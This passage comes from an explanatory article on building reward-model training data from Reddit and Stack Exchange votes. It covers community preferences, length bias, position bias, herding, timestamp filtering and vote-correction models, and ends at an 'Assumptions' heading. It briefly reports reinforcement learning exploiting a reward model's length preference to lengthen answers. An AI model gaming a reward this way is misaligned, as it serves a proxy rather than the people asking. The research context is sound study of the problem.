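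The first two columns of the table show how often the reward models predicted the vote label correctly. The third shows how often GPT-4 chose the language model that was given the subreddit's name over the one that wasn't. The last shows how often it chose an answer written for a random subreddit from the same theme over one written for the right subreddit. All figures are percentages.

| Theme | Reward model, no name | Reward model, with name | Name beats no name | Random name beats right name |
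|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

The community's name improved the reward models by 1.2 points at most, so most of what they could predict did not depend on knowing the community, perhaps partly because the question often reveals it. For the language models, the name helped less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question. A random name hurt performance most in politics, where communities differ in values as well as subject.

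Human judges gave a similar result for the language models. Across eight subreddits, they favoured the answer written with the name 46.5% of the time and the other answer 37.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Like GPT-4, these judges predicted which answer would get more upvotes, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Many were not regular members of the subreddits they judged.

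Wang and colleagues found much less variation within Stack Exchange. They trained separate reward models on Stack Overflow, Mathematics and the rest of the network, and the models scored within three points of one another on each of five general tests. They concluded that users of the same forum have consistent preferences whatever the topic. The two findings are compatible because Stack Exchange sites cover different subjects under similar rules, while subreddits about politics or gender may discuss the same subject from opposing points of view.

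When a dataset pools communities that disagree, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss fits their average preference. Suppose one community prefers a certain kind of answer 80% of the time and another prefers it 20% of the time. A model trained on the first alone would score that answer 1.39 higher than the alternative. Trained on equal numbers of pairs from both, without community names, it would score the two answers equally, even though both communities have strong preferences. If the first community supplied three-quarters of the pairs, that answer would score 0.62 higher. The larger community therefore determines which answer scores higher, though its size may have nothing to do with who will use the model. In ComPRed, just over half of the training pairs come from the subreddits on gender and sexuality.

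Language models' answers also differ from the answers forum users vote on. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model (220 million parameters) on Stack Exchange votes alone. They tested it on pairs of answers that language models had written to difficult research questions, with at least three paid annotators judging each pair. The reward model agreed with the majority of annotators on only 38.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On pairs comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT, the annotators preferred GPT-4's answer 94% of the time, and the reward model agreed with them on 28% of pairs.

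Results this far below chance suggest a systematic preference for features that the annotators' favourites lacked. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of machine-written answers contributed, along with noise in the votes and a shortage of off-topic answers in the training data. When they added pairs designed to teach other principles, such as preferring an answer supported by relevant evidence, agreement rose to 66.8%. This failure is not inevitable, since WorldPM's largest model, with over 300 times as many parameters, learned from votes to judge many kinds of machine-written answers.

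Rosset and colleagues' annotators also preferred ChatGPT's answer to the most upvoted human answer, by 57% to 43%. So even in 2023, the most upvoted forum answer was often not the best one available.

### Length and style

Length is the best-studied feature that votes reward. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports that always choosing the longer answer matched 59.6% of the labels in a sample of Stack Exchange pairs. A reward model given only which answer was longer would score the longer one about 0.4 higher in log-odds. This advantage is small in any one comparison, but reinforcement learning can exploit it on every question by making the language model write more.

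Accepted answers on Stack Overflow also tend to be long. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* found that the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time and averaged 1,160 characters, compared with 754 for the others. Burghardt and colleagues found that an answer's share of all the words on the page helped to predict its votes, and that such cues mattered more when there were more answers. They suggest that people faced with many answers may judge by what stands out instead of evaluating each one. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer answers usually took more effort and may be better as a result. Both explanations are probably partly true, and we can't separate their effects using a vote count.

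Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs, and it predicted 70% of the labels correctly. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.55. Reinforcement learning with this reward increased the average length of a language model's answers from 203 tokens to 257.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those from before reinforcement learning 59% of the time, compared with 58% when the reward model trained on votes was used. The experiment shows that a win over the original model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length. It doesn't prove that the longer answers were better, because the judges may have favoured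 length too.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Rosset and colleagues tested the StackLLaMA reward model, which also learned from Stack Exchange votes, on human comparisons of answers from WebGPT, a language model that searches the web. It chose the preferred answer 56.1% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have scored 56.7%.

#### Balancing the pairs by length

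Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On the Stack Exchange data, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and accuracy on the vote labels fell from 70% to 61.9%. Yet the language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote much shorter answers, averaging 148 tokens, and the simulated judges preferred them to those from the unbalanced version 57% of the time.

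The reward model that was worse at predicting votes was therefore better for training. Some of the accuracy it lost had come from predicting that the longer answer would win, which did little to improve the language model. But balancing hardly changed the correlation on a dataset of machine-written dialogue, where it fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

They also tried adding pairs in which one answer was to the question asked and the other was to a different question. On Stack Exchange, this lowered the correlation to 0.37 and raised accuracy slightly, to 72.6%. The language model's answers were still long, at 256 tokens, but the judges preferred them to the standard version's 58% of the time, so shortening answers was evidently not the only way to improve them.

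#### What changes with scale

These experiments used far less data than WorldPM, whose models also relied too heavily on length at first. Early on, those models were right on 82% of pairs when the preferred answer was longer and 57% when it was shorter. If the longer answer wins about 60% of pairs, as in Singhal and colleagues' sample, the models chose the longer answer about 66% of the time.

WorldPM's reliance on length weakened with model size as well as with training. Wang and colleagues also had WorldPM choose the best of 256 answers from another language model. The chosen answers became shorter as training continued, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model. They also found that headings, lists and bold text had less influence than length.

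More votes of the same kind can correct only the part of the bias that the model added. If voters themselves favour longer answers more than quality justifies, a model that predicts their votes perfectly will too.

### When a preference is not an error

A defender of vote data can reply that these are real preferences. If the members of a subreddit like long answers, or answers that fit their politics, a reward model that learns this has learned something true about them. Researchers who decide that the members should prefer something else are only replacing the members' taste with their own.

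Spangher and colleagues' results partly support this. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, a model trained on the text of the answers picked the accepted one 6.7 percentage points more often than a model that used only written criteria. People's choices evidently reflect standards that are hard to write down, and a developer who replaced those choices with a checklist would lose that information. But such a model also learns things other than taste. On r/WritingPrompts, where users write short stories, a model predicting upvotes became less accurate once the researchers removed the influence of features unrelated to a story's quality.

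A useful test is whether voters would stand by their votes if they had asked the question themselves and knew how the answer turned out. Someone who prefers a sourced history answer to a chatty one probably would. The readers who upvoted the sourdough pun would not, and few programmers would stand by an upvote for code that later let an attacker into their system. Votes of these last two kinds are sincere, but a model that imitates them will favor answers that don't help the person asking.

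Even a preference that passes this test may apply only to the people who hold it. The wrong-community results in *ComPO* suggest that a political answer tailored to one subreddit can be a poor one for another. The reply is therefore strongest when the model's users resemble the voters and the question is a matter of taste.

Length is harder to classify because it means something different when a language model writes the answer. A long forum answer takes its author time, so readers have some reason to treat length as a sign of care. A language model can add three paragraphs with almost no effort. Once training rewards it for doing so, length stops being evidence of effort, even if voters were right to value it in answers written by people.

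## Page position, posting time and the votes already shown

Two equally good answers to the same question can get very different scores for three reasons unrelated to their text. The first is exposure time, since the answer posted earlier collects votes before the other exists. The second is position bias, the extra votes an answer gets from appearing higher on the page, where more people read it. The third is herding, in which people follow the votes already shown, and it changes how readers vote rather than how many people read the answer.

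The evidence on these effects comes from real forums and from imitation forums with paid participants, so any effect on training labels is inferred from the votes.

### How a head start grows

On a site that sorts by score, each of these effects strengthens the next. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, and one in ten readers of each answer upvotes it. A is posted an hour before B, and 100 people read it in that hour. A therefore has 10 upvotes when B is posted, and the site lists A first. Over the next day, 500 more people open the page. All of them read A, but only 300 get as far as B. At one upvote per ten readers, A would gain 50 upvotes and B 30. But if seeing A's higher score raises the share of its readers who upvote it from 10% to 12%, A gains 60.

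The final scores are 70 and 30. Of the 40-point margin, 10 points came from exposure time, 20 from position and 10 from herding. The head start contributed only 10 points directly, but it also put A at the top, and without that neither position nor herding would have favoured A.

B would gain votes as fast as A only if 60 of its 300 readers upvoted it. That is 20%, twice the rate for A without herding. If B is only one and a half times as appealing as A, it falls further behind as more people visit. The label then wrongly favors A, and the growing vote margin makes it look increasingly reliable.

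### Posting time

Reposts on Reddit give a rough idea of how much timing and luck matter, because the content is the same each time. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) cites a study by Gilbert that found over half of the popular images on Reddit were reposts. A picture could get no upvotes the first time and thousands on its second or third appearance.

Those pictures competed with everything else in a subreddit, while the answers in a preference pair compete only with others on the same page. But comments can go unnoticed too. Glenski and Weninger's *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* reports that most comments in a sample from busy Reddit threads never received a vote. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, although popular posts often drew thousands. A good answer that arrives late may therefore keep its starting score of 1.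 That is below SHP's minimum, so the answer is left out of the reward model's training data.

On Stack Exchange, people find old questions through search engines and may vote on the answers years later. An hour's head start therefore matters mainly because it affects which answer appears first.

### Page position

Lerman and Hogg (2014) tested the effect of order directly in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look through 100 science stories and recommend the ones they found interesting. Some participants each saw the stories in a new random order. Over many random orders, no story gains a lasting advantage from its position, so the share of these participants who recommended a story measured its appeal. A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower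 down.

Other participants saw the stories in a non-random order. The table shows the correlation between votes and story appeal for these participants, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers ran two of the conditions twice, with new participants each time.

| Order of the stories | Correlation between votes and appeal |
|---|---|
| Most recently recommended first | 0.69 and 0.70 |
| Most votes first | 0.53 and 0.56 |
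| Same order for everyone | 0.36 |
| The same order reversed | 0.35 |

Sorting stories by votes did better than a fixed order, but after about 50 participants the order had almost stopped changing. The stories near the top kept collecting votes, and more appealing stories lower down could rarely overtake them. The two runs also produced different winners. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, the correlation between votes in the two runs was 0.34, too weak to distinguish from chance. When recently recommended stories went to the top instead, the correlation was 0.81. If forums behave like this, rerunning a page with the same answers and new visitors would reverse some of its preference labels.

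Sorting by votes put more of the appealing stories near the top than sorting by recent recommendations did. This is useful to readers, so sites have a reason to sort by votes even if it makes the votes less informative.

#### Shorter lists

Position matters less on most question pages than in a list of 100 stories, because most questions have only a few answers. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) asked paid participants to choose the best answer to real questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. With eight answers in random order and no scores, participants favoured those near the top. With two answers, they chose the second slightly more often, which the researchers could not explain. The result for longer lists agrees with *The Myopia of Crowds*, which found that Stack Exchange voters relied more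 on position as the number of answers grew.

A change on Stack Exchange provides stronger evidence. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, then switched to a random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman compared about 200,000 Stack Overflow votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it. They used only votes for one of two tied answers, so the displayed scores could not explain the choice. They also excluded questions with an accepted answer, since the tick marking it could have influenced voters.

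The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random. This advantage grew with the number of answers on the page. On pages with 15 answers, the older one received about 45% of the votes when it came first and 35% under random order. Random order puts it first half the time, so it must have received about 25% when it came second, which means that moving above the newer answer nearly doubled its share.

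The older answer got less than half of the votes on these pages even when it came first. One likely reason is that the newer answer had reached the same score in less time, which suggests that voters liked it more. If voters liked two answers equally, the same shift in the odds would give the upper one about 61% of the votes. If that answer stayed on top, it would finish ahead about 85% of the time after 21 votes and about 99% after 101, so more votes would make the label more predictable without making it more accurate.

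An earlier analysis of the same change found no significant position bias, apparently because it combined pages with few answers and pages with many. The distinction matters for training data because pages with many answers can also supply far more pairs.

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman also compared their participants with real voters on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. In this part of the experiment, participants saw answers ordered by score, with the scores displayed, as on Stack Exchange, but the scores were random numbers. With two answers, participants chose the top one almost exactly as often as real voters did, even though the real voters' top answer was the one earlier voters had preferred. The researchers conclude that position usually matters more than quality, which goes slightly beyond the evidence because paid participants may rely on position more than people who came to the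 page with a question. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top answer more strongly than participants did, perhaps because of its quality.

### How well scores still track quality

Despite these effects, popular posts tend to be better than unpopular ones. Stoddard recorded the votes and position of articles every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, in five subreddits and on Hacker News, a similar site about technology. Stoddard estimated the score each article would have received if readers had seen articles in random order with no scores shown, and called this its quality. The method had worked well on data from MusicLab, an experiment in which some visitors saw songs ranked by downloads and others saw them in random order. Its estimates from the ranked lists explained 80% of the variation in downloads under random order.

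The correlation between quality and actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News. On Reddit, it ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.75 in r/todayilearned. If quality and score follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, correlations from 0.54 to 0.80 mean that the better of two randomly chosen articles has the higher score about 69% to 80% of the time. Labels made from such pairs would be wrong between a fifth and a third of the time, and the errors would favour articles that got lucky early on.

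These estimates cover only articles that people noticed. About 5,000 articles went up on Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 appeared in its main ranking. Stoddard suggests that popularity has two stages. Many articles disappear whatever their quality, and among the rest, the better ones tend to do better. Preference datasets with a minimum score benefit from drawing mostly on the second group. But two answers to one question may be closer in quality than two random news stories, which would make them harder to rank correctly.

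*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) describes a less favourable result from earlier research, a game called GuessTheKarma. Players chose between two Reddit images without seeing their scores or ranks. Over 400 pairs, Reddit's scores did not predict very well which image players preferred. The game resembles the test a preference label should pass, although its players may have had different tastes from the Reddit users who voted. Stoddard's estimates avoid that problem because they come from the same users' votes, but they depend on a statistical model being right.

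### Votes that readers can see

To measure herding, researchers need to change an answer's score without changing the answer. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in an experiment published in *Science* in 2013. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* includes the abstract. On a social news site similar to Reddit, they gave randomly chosen comments an upvote or a downvote as soon as they appeared, and compared them with comments they left alone. Random selection should have made the groups equally good on average, so any later difference must have come from the added vote.

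A planted upvote made later positive votes 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. A planted downvote had no such lasting effect because other users corrected it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor attribute this herding to changed opinions, higher turnout and a general tendency on the site to vote up. The strength of the herding depended on the topic and on whether the earlier votes came from friends or enemies.

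An effect of 25% is large enough to reverse many preference labels. Suppose two answers would have finished with scores of 12 and 10. If an early reader upvotes the weaker answer and the vote has the average effect, that answer finishes with 12.5 and the label favours it. A single early vote could reverse the label for any pair with a score ratio below 1.25. The first real reader's vote can have the same effect as a planted one.

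#### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same for the newest comment on a post that was rising in popularity. Both programs waited a random time of up to an hour before voting. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final score and subtracted their own vote.

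The table compares the average changes in final scores with those in the 2013 experiment.

| | Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, comments | Glenski and Weninger, posts | Glenski and Weninger, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted upvote | +25% | +11% | no significant change |
| Planted downvote | corrected by users | −5% | −37% |
| Default order | by time | by score and age | by votes |

Both experiments show that one early upvote can attract more. Their results differ for downvotes, probably because the sites ordered their pages differently. The site Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied listed comments by time, so a planted vote changed the number beside a comment but not its position. On Reddit, a vote changes both. A single downvote may push a new comment out of the 200 that Reddit displays, so people who would have corrected the vote never see the comment. Glenski and Weninger likewise think upvoted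 posts gained largely from greater visibility, so their figures combine herding with position bias.

This suggests that an undeserved early downvote does more damage to a dataset built from Reddit than an undeserved early upvote. If the downvoted comment ends up below the minimum score, the dataset excludes it. Otherwise, it may appear as the rejected answer in many pairs.

Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, while a few reached the thousands and dominated the average. A planted upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Planted upvotes did not significantly raise the average score of comments, but rank-based tests, which a few huge scores cannot dominate, did detect higher scores among upvoted comments too. An upvote that arrived an hour late still helped a post but had no clear effect on a comment's score.

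The comment results are somewhat uncertain. The three groups should have been about equal, as they were for posts, but they contained 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 left alone. Chance would almost never produce differences this large among 96,486 comments. If comments dropped out of the groups for different reasons, part of the 37% fall could reflect which comments remained.

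#### Scores without the change in position

Lerman and Hogg also used their science stories to measure herding more cleanly. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2014), they showed participants how many earlier participants had voted for each story, and controlled for the story's position and appeal. Stories with the highest counts got about twice as many votes as those with the lowest. The corresponding ratio was about four for position and three for appeal, so visible votes had a smaller effect than either.

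Seeing the vote counts changed people's judgement as well as their attention. Among participants who opened a story to read it in full, 50% voted for it when no counts were shown and 66% when they were, rising to 75% for stories with above-average counts. Participants who saw counts also spent about 20% less time on the task, evidently because some of them relied partly on earlier votes instead of judging the stories themselves.

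Hogg and Lerman found that showing vote counts did not significantly change how well the votes matched the stories' appeal. The counts mostly made popular stories more popular. If the same is true of forums, herding will often widen the margin between two answers without changing which is ahead. The label is then still correct, but a large margin or score ratio is weaker evidence than it appears, because later voters were partly repeating earlier ones. However, when everyone saw the stories in the same order, the correlation between votes and appeal fell from 0.45 to 0.34 once counts were visible, and the experiment may have been too small to show whether that fall was real.

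In Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman's experiment with random scores, a higher score made no difference once they controlled for position. This does not rule out herding, because they sorted the answers by those scores, so the highest-scored answer was always at the top. Participants looked less at answers lower on the page when scores were visible. They may have trusted the order more because the scores seemed to justify it.

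*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested awards instead of votes. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave awards to randomly chosen posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users, from either an account that looked human or one that was plainly a bot. Each award put a public badge below the post. Recipients did not write more afterwards than users who received nothing, and their later contributions did not attract more votes or replies. The researchers did not measure whether the badge brought votes to the post that carried it, which would be a closer parallel to herding, so the study does not contradict the earlier experiments.

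### Separating the effects in existing votes

Experiments with planted votes are rare, partly because they interfere with a working site. Most researchers have only past votes, where the effect of an answer's quality is hard to separate from other effects. A good answer gets both early and later votes because of its quality, so an ordinary regression of later votes on early ones will overestimate herding.

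Dev and colleagues tried to remove the influence of quality with an instrumental variable, which affects the suspected cause but has no other connection to the outcome. They used how soon an answer appeared after the question, and whether it was the first, second or a later answer. An early answer has more time to collect initial votes, and they argue that its timing is unrelated to its quality and affects later votes only through those initial votes.

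The calculation first predicts each answer's early votes and position from its timing and its author's reputation, a rough measure of expertise. These predictions vary with timing but should not vary with the answer's unobserved quality. The calculation then measures how later votes depend on the predictions. If answers that were ahead only because of their timing later receive more votes, quality cannot be the reason.

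They applied this to three Stack Exchange sites, using data from 2017. The table gives their estimates, counting the first 5% of the votes on a question's answers as "early". Larger numbers mean a stronger effect on later votes.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variable | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
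| Mathematics | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| Super User | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It also understated the effect of position, with the largest gap, a factor of 1.9, on the English site. On Mathematics the two estimates were almost the same. A developer who used ordinary regression to correct vote data would therefore remove too much herding and, on some sites, too little position bias.

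Both effects shrank when Dev and colleagues counted more of the votes as early. On the English site, the estimate for position fell from 0.401 to 0.204 as the cut-off rose from 5% to 30% of the votes. They conclude that the first few votes matter most. That is plausible, but a later cut-off also leaves fewer votes to influence, which may explain some of the decline.

#### How far to trust the estimates

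The method assumes that timing is unrelated to quality, which no test can confirm. Someone who answers second can read the first answer and improve on it, while a person who answers within minutes may know the subject well or may have written in haste. The author's reputation captures only part of these differences.

In a later thesis, *Modeling the Successes and Failures of Content-Based Platforms* (2021), Dev lists other assumptions. The calculation treats everyone who votes after the early period as having seen the same scores in the same positions, although both change as votes arrive. It also assumes that people used the default order and that links from search engines or social media had no effect.

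The sign of the position estimates is also puzzling. Dev and colleagues number positions from 1 at the top, so a positive estimate would normally mean that answers lower on the page gained more votes. They interpret it as an advantage for higher answers, which suggests that they reversed the scale in the calculation. The experiments and the 2009 change to tied answers are therefore better evidence of position bias, and these estimates are most useful for showing how misleading a simple regression can be.

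#### The author's reputation

Stack Exchange also shows each author's reputation score and badges beside the answer. Skilled authors earn more of both and write better answers, so it is again hard to separate the effect of the display from that of skill using ordinary regression. This time, Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered. Someone who happened to answer popular questions will have collected more votes and badges than an equally skilled person who answered obscure ones.

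The reputation score had little effect on votes, but gold badges, the rarest kind, had a substantial effect. Ordinary regression understated the badge effect by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The estimate would be too high if skilled authors tend to choose popular questions, because some of the measured effect would be due to skill.

A reward model given only text could learn to favour the way established members write, such as their formatting or confident tone, even though it cannot learn to reward their badges.

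Biased votes may also affect which answers get written. According to the Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Votes as Social Judgement*, a summary by the same research team, the study began when the researchers noticed that people who joined a Stack Exchange site later contributed fewer answers per month than early members. They wondered whether biased votes were discouraging these newcomers. Their results show that newcomers are at a disadvantage, but not that this is why they write less. If it is, some answers that a reward model could have learned from were never written, and correcting the recorded votes cannot recover them.

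## Correcting votes for position, time and herding

A dataset builder can keep only the pairs whose vote ranking is unlikely to have been decided by position, time or herding, which requires little data beyond the posting times. A more ambitious approach uses the history of votes to estimate how people would have voted without these effects. Researchers have tested reward models trained on pairs selected by posting time, but apparently none trained on labels made from such estimates.

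### The timestamp rule

To offset the greater exposure of early comments, Stanford included a pair in SHP only if the later comment had the higher score despite having less time to collect votes. This rule would discard the previous section's example of two equally good answers, posted an hour apart, that finish with scores of 70 and 30.

In one place, Stanford's documentation states the condition backwards, requiring the preferred comment to be written "no later than" the other. This contradicts the documentation's explanation of the rule and the dataset's seconds_difference field. That field records how long after the rejected comment the preferred one appeared, and it is never negative. A developer who followed the printed condition would keep almost exactly the pairs the rule is meant to remove.

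The rule sometimes guarantees little, as the documentation's own example shows. A user of r/askculinary asks how to take raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds. One comment, which suggests an enzyme called Pectinex, scored 340. The other, about raspberry juice as a dye, scored 166. The Pectinex comment was posted only two seconds later, so neither comment had a meaningful head start.

The timestamp rule does not correct for what happened after the comments were posted. If the Pectinex comment happened to get the first few upvotes, it would have moved up the page, where more people would have read it and seen its higher score. Position and herding could then have produced much of the gap. The timestamps don't show that the label is right, though it probably is, because the dye comment doesn't answer the question. If the dye comment had scored higher, the rule would have discarded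 the pair, even though a two-second lead could not explain the result.

SHP's timing rule gives more protection when the two comments were posted further apart. A comment posted three hours after its rival usually starts below it, when the rival already has votes. To finish ahead, the later comment has to overcome its lower position and the rival's higher visible score as well as the lost time. SHP stores the gap for every pair, so a developer can require a minimum, though this leaves fewer pairs. Stanford acknowledges that herding remains, and that the labels might have been different if users had voted without seeing the scores.

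Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) corrected for time differently in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They trained DialogRPT, a set of models that rank replies in a conversation, partly on 40.7 million pairs of Reddit replies labelled by net votes. Both replies in a pair answered the same comment within an hour of each other, and their scores had to differ by at least a set amount. Either reply could have the higher score, so this method keeps pairs in which the earlier reply really was better.

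But an hour on a busy page was enough to produce the 40-point margin between equally good answers in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues accept that visibility and social influence may still affect their pairs, so they had five judges compare each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. They used the results to decide how much weight to give the vote-based model in their final ranking.

Of the two methods, SHP's rule is the safer choice when answers appear hours apart, because their order matters a great deal. But discarding half of the results wastes data when the answers appear seconds apart, since it hardly matters which came first.

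### What the rule does for a reward model

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained with and without a timestamp rule. In each of their 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of r/WritingPrompts stories, the later story had more upvotes. They also required at least 10 upvotes per story and a gap of at least 25%, and removed pairs until the longer story won about as often as the shorter one.

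To check these choices, they trained reward models with about a billion parameters on two larger, less filtered datasets. Accuracy levelled off at 65% with the first, which had 395,000 pairs and ignored posting times. It reached 70% with the second, which had 1.03 million pairs and used the timestamp rule but dropped the minimum of 10 upvotes, although that model preferred the longer story in most comparisons. The fully filtered dataset gave better results than either, with far fewer pairs.

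The five-point difference suggests that the rule helps, but the comparison favours the rule. The test pairs follow it too, so the winner is always the later text in both training and testing. A reward model isn't given posting times, but the text may reveal which answer came later. On a question page, for example, a late answer may correct an earlier one or begin by agreeing with it. A model trained under the rule could learn to favour such wording and score higher on the test as a result. The same could happen with SHP, whose test pairs also follow its rule. The two larger datasets also differed in size and in the minimum number of upvotes, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

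A test with independent readers avoids the problem, and Fein and colleagues ran one for their best model. The model ranked 64 stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for each of 40 prompts. When 46 paid participants compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories, they chose the highest-ranked one 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked one 41%. This suggests the model had learned something from Reddit votes that also applied to machine-written stories. But 57% is a modest result for a comparison between extremes, and the researchers did not repeat the test with a model trained without the timestamp rule.

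Researchers still use this data. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses human critiques to help train reward models, includes LitBench's training pairs in its data mixture. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) takes prompts from LitBench and judges the resulting stories with a reward model trained to predict Reddit upvotes.

### The Chinese Voting Process

Posting times don't show what people saw when they voted. A complete history of the votes would, because anyone could replay it to work out each answer's score and position at each vote.

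In *Beyond Exchangeability*, Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016) used such histories to build a model called the Chinese Voting Process. The name comes from the Chinese restaurant process, a statistical model in which new customers tend to join the tables that already have the most people. In the voting model, each visit to a page has two steps. The user first chooses an answer, usually one near the top, or writes a new one. The user then votes on the chosen answer. The chance of an upvote depends on the answer's unseen quality, the shares of upvotes and downvotes it already has, and its length compared with the other answers.

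The order of votes matters in this model because it treats a vote against the earlier majority as stronger evidence than one that follows it. Suppose one answer gets three upvotes and then three downvotes, and another gets three downvotes and then three upvotes. Both end with a net vote of zero, but the model rates the first answer as clearly worse because its first downvote came from someone who disagreed with every earlier voter.

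Lee and colleagues fitted the model to 82 Stack Exchange forums and to Amazon product reviews. They then compared its quality estimates with the tone of the comments under each answer or review. The estimates matched the tone more closely than the order on the page did, with an average error of 0.012 against 0.028.

However, the model accounts for position only partly. Position affects which answer a user chooses, but the quality estimate comes only from the second step, which does not depend on position. Three upvotes at the bottom of a page therefore count the same as three at the top.

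### Counterfactual Voting Adjustment

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, added position to the voting step. Their method, CVA, estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had appeared at a different position with different earlier votes. It gives the probability that a vote is an upvote as

P(upvote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D)),

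where σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The terms are:

- q, the quality of the answer, which the method is meant to find;
- R, the share of the answer's earlier votes that were upvotes;
- L, its length relative to the other answers;
- D, its position on the page, with 1 at the top.

The strengths of herding (λ) and position bias (β) are the same throughout a community, while the preference for length (ν) can differ between questions.

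Suppose β is 3 and the other terms add up to zero. At the top of the page, the position term is 1.5 and the chance of an upvote is 82%. In second place the term is 1 and the chance is 73%, and in fifth place they are 0.5 and 62%. An upvote is less likely in fifth place than at the top, so a fifth-place upvote is better evidence of quality.

Liu and colleagues choose the values that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, minus a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared values. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero shows how much each vote counts:

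q = the sum, over the answer's votes, of (v − p),

where v is 1 for an upvote and 0 for a downvote, and p is the probability of an upvote that the fitted model gives at that point. If the model expected an upvote with 80% probability, an upvote adds only 0.2 to the answer's quality, while a downvote subtracts 0.8.

Finally, CVA averages the predicted probability of an upvote over many combinations of position and earlier votes, while keeping the answer the same. This removes the advantage the answer got from its actual position and earlier votes.

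#### Two small examples

Liu and colleagues first tried the method on invented pages. On one page, answers A and B each get three upvotes, but A is always listed first. The method leaves out the first vote on each answer because it has no earlier votes as context. The remaining votes give B a score of 0.486 and A a score of 0.466. The formula for q gives A's upvotes an average probability of about 77% and B's about 76%. The adjustment is in the right direction but tiny, which is reasonable for so few votes.

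When all the votes are downvotes, B gets −0.486 and A gets −0.467. Liu and colleagues take this to confirm that votes lower on the page should count for more, but the result depends on fitting a page that contains only downvotes, which makes β negative. In a community where a high position attracts upvotes, β is positive, so a downvote at the top is more surprising than one lower down, and the equation would give it more weight.

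In the other example, which concerns herding, two answers are fixed at the top and each gets three upvotes and three downvotes. Answer A gets all its upvotes first and is rated −0.146. Answer B's votes alternate, and it is rated −0.118. A is rated lower because its downvotes went against a stronger majority of upvotes.

The votes are evenly split, but both ratings are negative because the ignored first vote was an upvote in each case, leaving two upvotes and three downvotes. Ignoring the first vote hardly matters on a page with hundreds of votes, but on a page with six it affects the rating more than the order of the votes does.

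#### Rebuilding the order of the votes

The real data came from the October 2022 version of Stack Exchange's public archive. For each question, Liu and colleagues sorted the votes on all its answers by timestamp and numbered them, so they could recover the earlier votes and the position of each answer at every step. They left out votes cast on an answer after it was accepted, because the site had several times changed how it displayed accepted answers. They also excluded closed and locked questions, and questions with fewer than five answers besides the accepted one.

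The public timestamps are less precise than this procedure requires. According to a 2010 reply in *in question timeline api all votes have the same timestamp*, Stack Exchange deliberately reduces them to the day, which makes it harder to work out who cast a vote. An analysis of early Stack Overflow data, *stack overflow short tail*, found that about 55% of votes arrived on the day of the post. These include the early votes that matter most for herding. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they ordered votes from the same day. If the order is partly arbitrary, so are the positions and earlier votes that the method calculates from it.

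Reddit poses a bigger problem because it publishes only a net score for each comment. CVA needs the history of votes, so it cannot correct existing Reddit datasets such as SHP. A researcher could record the scores on new pages every few minutes, as Stoddard did in 2014, but this would not recover the histories of old pages.

#### Assumptions

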